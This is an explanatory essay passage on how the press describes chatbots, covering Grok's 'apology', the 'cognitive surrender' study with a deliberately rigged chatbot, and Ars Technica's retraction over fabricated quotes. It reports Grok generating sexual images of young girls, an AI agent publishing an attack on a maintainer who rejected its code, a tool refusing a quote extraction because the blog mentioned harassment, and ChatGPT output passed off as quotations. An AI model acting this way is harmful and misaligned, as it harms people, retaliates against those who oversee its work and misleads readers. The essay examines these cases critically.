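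The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of making such predictions. The physical stance is based on what a thing is made of, the design stance on what it is for, and the intentional stance on the beliefs and goals that would make sense of its behaviour. Nobody can predict a chatbot's next reply by tracing billions of numbers through a network, so the intentional stance is often the only practical one. The philosopher Keith Frankish argues that a chatbot would be useless if nobody could take the intentional stance towards it.

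Hullman accepts much of this but sees a danger in how easily people slip from speaking as if a machine has mental states to believing that it does. McCarthy's examples mostly involve predicting what a program will do next, where little is at stake. Much more is at stake when a suicidal person assumes that a chatbot understands them. Frankish also limits the stance, and would ascribe to a language model only one desire in this as-if sense, to play the game of human-like chat that its developers trained it to play. Hullman suggests saying "so-called reasoning", which serves the same purpose as Ars Technica's quotation marks around "reasoning".

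"Grok apologizes" fails even the test that the most sympathetic defenders of such language propose, whether or not machines have minds. If mental words are justified when they help us predict behaviour, we should be able to predict from an apology that whoever made it will try to stop. Grok went on producing the images. We can predict the remorse, the defiance and the Jar Jar Binks version by assuming that it plays whatever part a user requests.

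### One headline, rewritten

The table below compares Newsweek's headline with two rewrites, one that explains where the text came from and one that focuses on the company.

| Headline | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls | Something went wrong, and whoever is responsible is sorry. |
| User Has Grok Write an Apology for Sexual Image of Young Girls | The apology exists because somebody ordered it. Whether xAI is sorry remains unknown. |
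| xAI Offers No Explanation After Grok Generates Sexual Image of Young Girls | A company makes this product, and it hasn't accounted for what happened. |

The first rewrite is accurate, but a reader might ask why anyone would print it. The second drops the apology and reports something readers might want to know, though a newsroom could honestly run it only if it had asked xAI. Neither requires a view on whether Grok is aware of anything.

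The second rewrite keeps "Grok generates", which Bender and Inie would probably reject because it makes the software the actor. Their advice to name the person using the system would give something like "X User Makes Sexual Image of Young Girls With Grok". That headline avoids anthropomorphism, but it also puts responsibility on the user, as the company's lawyers want. A headline can therefore avoid human verbs for a chatbot and still leave out the company that made it. Orland's headline corrects the verb, as the first rewrite does, but a reader would still need the reporting to learn that xAI had not apologised either.

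## Trust in AI answers: the "cognitive surrender" study and a retracted article

On 3 April 2026, Ars Technica published an article by Orland about whether people check a chatbot's answers, headlined "'Cognitive surrender' leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds".

The term "cognitive surrender" comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), a working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They define it as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a limited task, such as giving a sum to a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

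### Seven puzzles and a rigged chatbot

For their first experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has an intuitive but wrong answer, and finding the right one takes a little work. Gizmodo's *‘Cognitive Surrender’ Is a New and Useful Term* gives a well-known example: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people want to say 100.

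Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT in the survey window. Shaw and Nave gave the chatbot hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. Because they planted the mistakes, their results don't show how often chatbots err or whether chatbots reason.

Participants opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Average confidence was 77% among people with access to the chatbot and 65% among those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

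In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In a third, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Everyone in both experiments also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, for comparison.

| Puzzles solved correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
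| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The last two columns include puzzles on which people had access to the chatbot but never opened it.

Pay and feedback made people check the chatbot's answers more. Those who opened the chat rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. But pay and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone, and wrong chatbot answers still lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points from that higher level, compared with 12 points for the other group. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it doesn't suggest that pay and feedback reduced the harm.

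### What the 73.2% is a share of

Orland reported that people accepted "faulty AI reasoning" in 73.2% of cases and overruled it in only 19.7%, across the three experiments' total of 1,372 participants and over 9,500 trials. Ben Werdmuller, who blogs about technology, media and society, quotes the passage in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, a post that reuses the Ars Technica headline.

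The numbers match the paper, which reports 9,593 trials, though its separate samples add up to 1,375 people, a discrepancy too small to matter. But the percentages cover only the trials in which someone opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong, probably about 2,000 of them. The 19.7% includes only cases in which people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one. In another 7.1%, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong, so people overruled the chatbot in 26.8% of these trials.

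The 73.2% figure also overstates the chatbot's effect. Its wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "surrendered" might have given the same answer without help. The fall in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5% in the first experiment, is a better measure of the harm. If people who opened the chat were otherwise like those who didn't, their accuracy fell by about 27 points, which is still a lot.

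Shaw and Nave also did not directly observe whether people scrutinized the chatbot's answers. They classified a trial as surrender if the person gave the chatbot's wrong answer, and as offloading if the person gave the right answer instead. Somebody who thought hard, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as surrendering. A person who ignored the chatbot and solved the puzzle alone would count as offloading, despite having delegated nothing.

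Orland wrote "faulty AI reasoning" in his own voice, without scare quotes or the qualifier "simulated". He may have meant only the explanations that came with the answers, but a writer who objected to the word "reasoning" on principle could easily have written something else, such as "faulty AI answers". The line under the headline, which Werdmuller also reproduces, does say "answers", but it puts quotation marks around "faulty", even though nobody disputes that those answers were wrong.

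### When copying the answer makes sense

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Suppose a person would solve 46 of 100 puzzles alone and a chatbot solves 90. By copying every answer, that person accepts all ten of the chatbot's mistakes, a surrender rate of 100%, but nearly doubles their score to 90.

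Half-hearted checking could even make results worse. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat rejected 7.3% of its right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, someone using the 90% chatbot would reject six or seven right answers out of 100 and correct at most two wrong ones, scoring about 85 instead of 90. People might check differently if they knew the chatbot's record.

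The third experiment shows the same point with real data. The chatbot was right about half the time. People without pay or feedback were slightly less accurate than that, solving 42% of the puzzles alone and 50% with access to the chatbot. People with pay and feedback were already more accurate than the chatbot, so on average they had nothing to gain from it. They solved 64% alone and 63% with access.

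*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance on AI, applies a stricter standard. Reliance is appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Copying every answer doesn't meet this standard, even when it raises accuracy. The standard is better when a single mistake has serious consequences, but if only the total score matters, judging each answer may not be worth the effort.

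Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used an AI adviser that was almost always wrong, to try to rule out the possibility that people had good reason to defer to it. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. In one experiment, they declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% when they could ask it for advice. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76.

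Money also helped a little in this study. When people gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked for advice less often, and those with access to AI got 17% right, compared with 10% without the incentive. Shaw and Nave had introduced pay and feedback together, so their design can't separate the effects of the two. Marcoccia and colleagues varied only the money, so their result suggests that a financial stake has some effect by itself.

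But the participants didn't know that their adviser was useless. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried several leading models, which frequently got all but the hardest question right. The experiments show that trust can be badly misplaced, but they don't show that it was foolish, because a person used to those models had some reason to expect a good answer.

### How the term spread

Gizmodo's article opens with Orland's report of 3 April, and its writer admits that "maybe" the term deserved notice sooner, as it had been around since January. Orland helped spread the term but didn't introduce it to the press, since Futurism's *Just Giving Up* had already covered the study.

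Gizmodo reports that participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, while Orland reports 73.2%. Both figures are correct, because Gizmodo used the first experiment and Orland used all three. Gizmodo also warned readers that many psychology results have failed to replicate. Marcoccia and colleagues have since found the same lower accuracy and higher confidence with a different task, which makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke.

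Werdmuller included the post in *Notable links* (2026), his round-up of 17 April, and argued that the more managers press people to use AI, the more faulty reasoning those people might accept. The experiments only partly support this. People accepted 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers under the 30-second limit and 74.6% without it, so time pressure didn't make them accept more. It did make them much less likely to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

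Werdmuller also wrote that AI "can't reason particularly well". That may be true, but the study can't support it because the errors were planted. Even a perfect reasoner following the same hidden instructions would have given the same wrong answers.

Four days after Orland's article, the research firm The Capitol Forum interviewed Shaw and Nave. In the *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), the host suggested that AI makes people dumber. Nave was wary of the word and replied that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it", but he worried that people would gradually lose skills they no longer practised. Shaw worried that someone who gets good results from AI in coding would start to trust it on subjects where it is less reliable. The experiments tested neither concern, since each participant faced only seven puzzles.

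Other researchers have nonetheless applied the term to learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they built, and interprets this pattern as population-scale surrender. In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Shaw advised people who want to protect their skills to form an answer first and then use AI to challenge it.

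### The retracted article

Seven weeks before Orland's report on the study, Ars Technica had published unchecked AI output under his byline and Edwards's.

Their article of Friday 13 February 2026 was about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting tool for the programming language Python. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an account that he identified as an AI agent, a program that uses an LLM to carry out tasks. The account then published a post attacking him. Ars Technica's headline presented the attack as the agent's own act, though the article itself may have been more careful. 404 Media cautions in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that a person could have been posing as an AI, a possibility Orland had raised about Dudesy.

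The article attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he never wrote, including a prediction that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Shambaugh pointed out the error himself. In a passage reproduced in Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI*, he adds that Ars Technica had not contacted him.

Edwards said he had been working in bed with a fever. He had tried to extract verbatim passages from the blog with an experimental AI tool, and when it failed he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), the first tool had refused because the blog post mentioned harassment. Techdirt attributes the failure to the blog's protection against AI crawlers. Edwards ended up with paraphrases in his notes and used them as quotations without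 checking them against the blog.

Edwards took "full responsibility" and said that Orland had "no role in this error". Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled* also quotes him as saying that Orland had trusted him to provide accurate quotes. Ars Technica took the article down, on the same day according to 404 Media and two days later according to TheWrap. The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised and restated the site's rule against publishing AI-generated material unless it is clearly labelled and used for demonstration. Orland shared Fisher's note on Bluesky and wrote, "I always have and always will abide by that rule", with the qualification that this was to the best of his knowledge when a story is published. Ars Technica then dismissed Edwards, as Harrison Dupré confirmed.

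Edwards had covered AI for years and knew that chatbots invent things, but he still needed to check the quotations against the blog. Searching it for each quoted sentence would have taken minutes. The argument for accepting answers from a usually reliable system doesn't apply to quotations, because one invented quotation is enough to get an article retracted, however many others are accurate.

The case also shows how hard it can be to tell offloading from surrender. Extracting quotations is a limited task, like doing a sum on a calculator, and Edwards never meant to hand over his judgement. But he did not check the quotations, and that was enough to produce the same result as surrender. Orland relied on a colleague, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that he knew where the quotations came from.

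None of this counts for or against Orland's view of machine reasoning, because reporters have to compare quotations with their source whatever they think of LLMs' ability to reason.

Ars Technica later published a fuller AI policy. According to a summary in Random Chaos' *Ars Technica publishes its newsroom AI policy*, it bars reporters from using AI to extract or summarise material that they attribute to a named source. The rule covers what Edwards was trying to do with the first tool, even before anything went wrong. A co-author in Orland's position would still have to check the blog to know whether a colleague had followed the rule.
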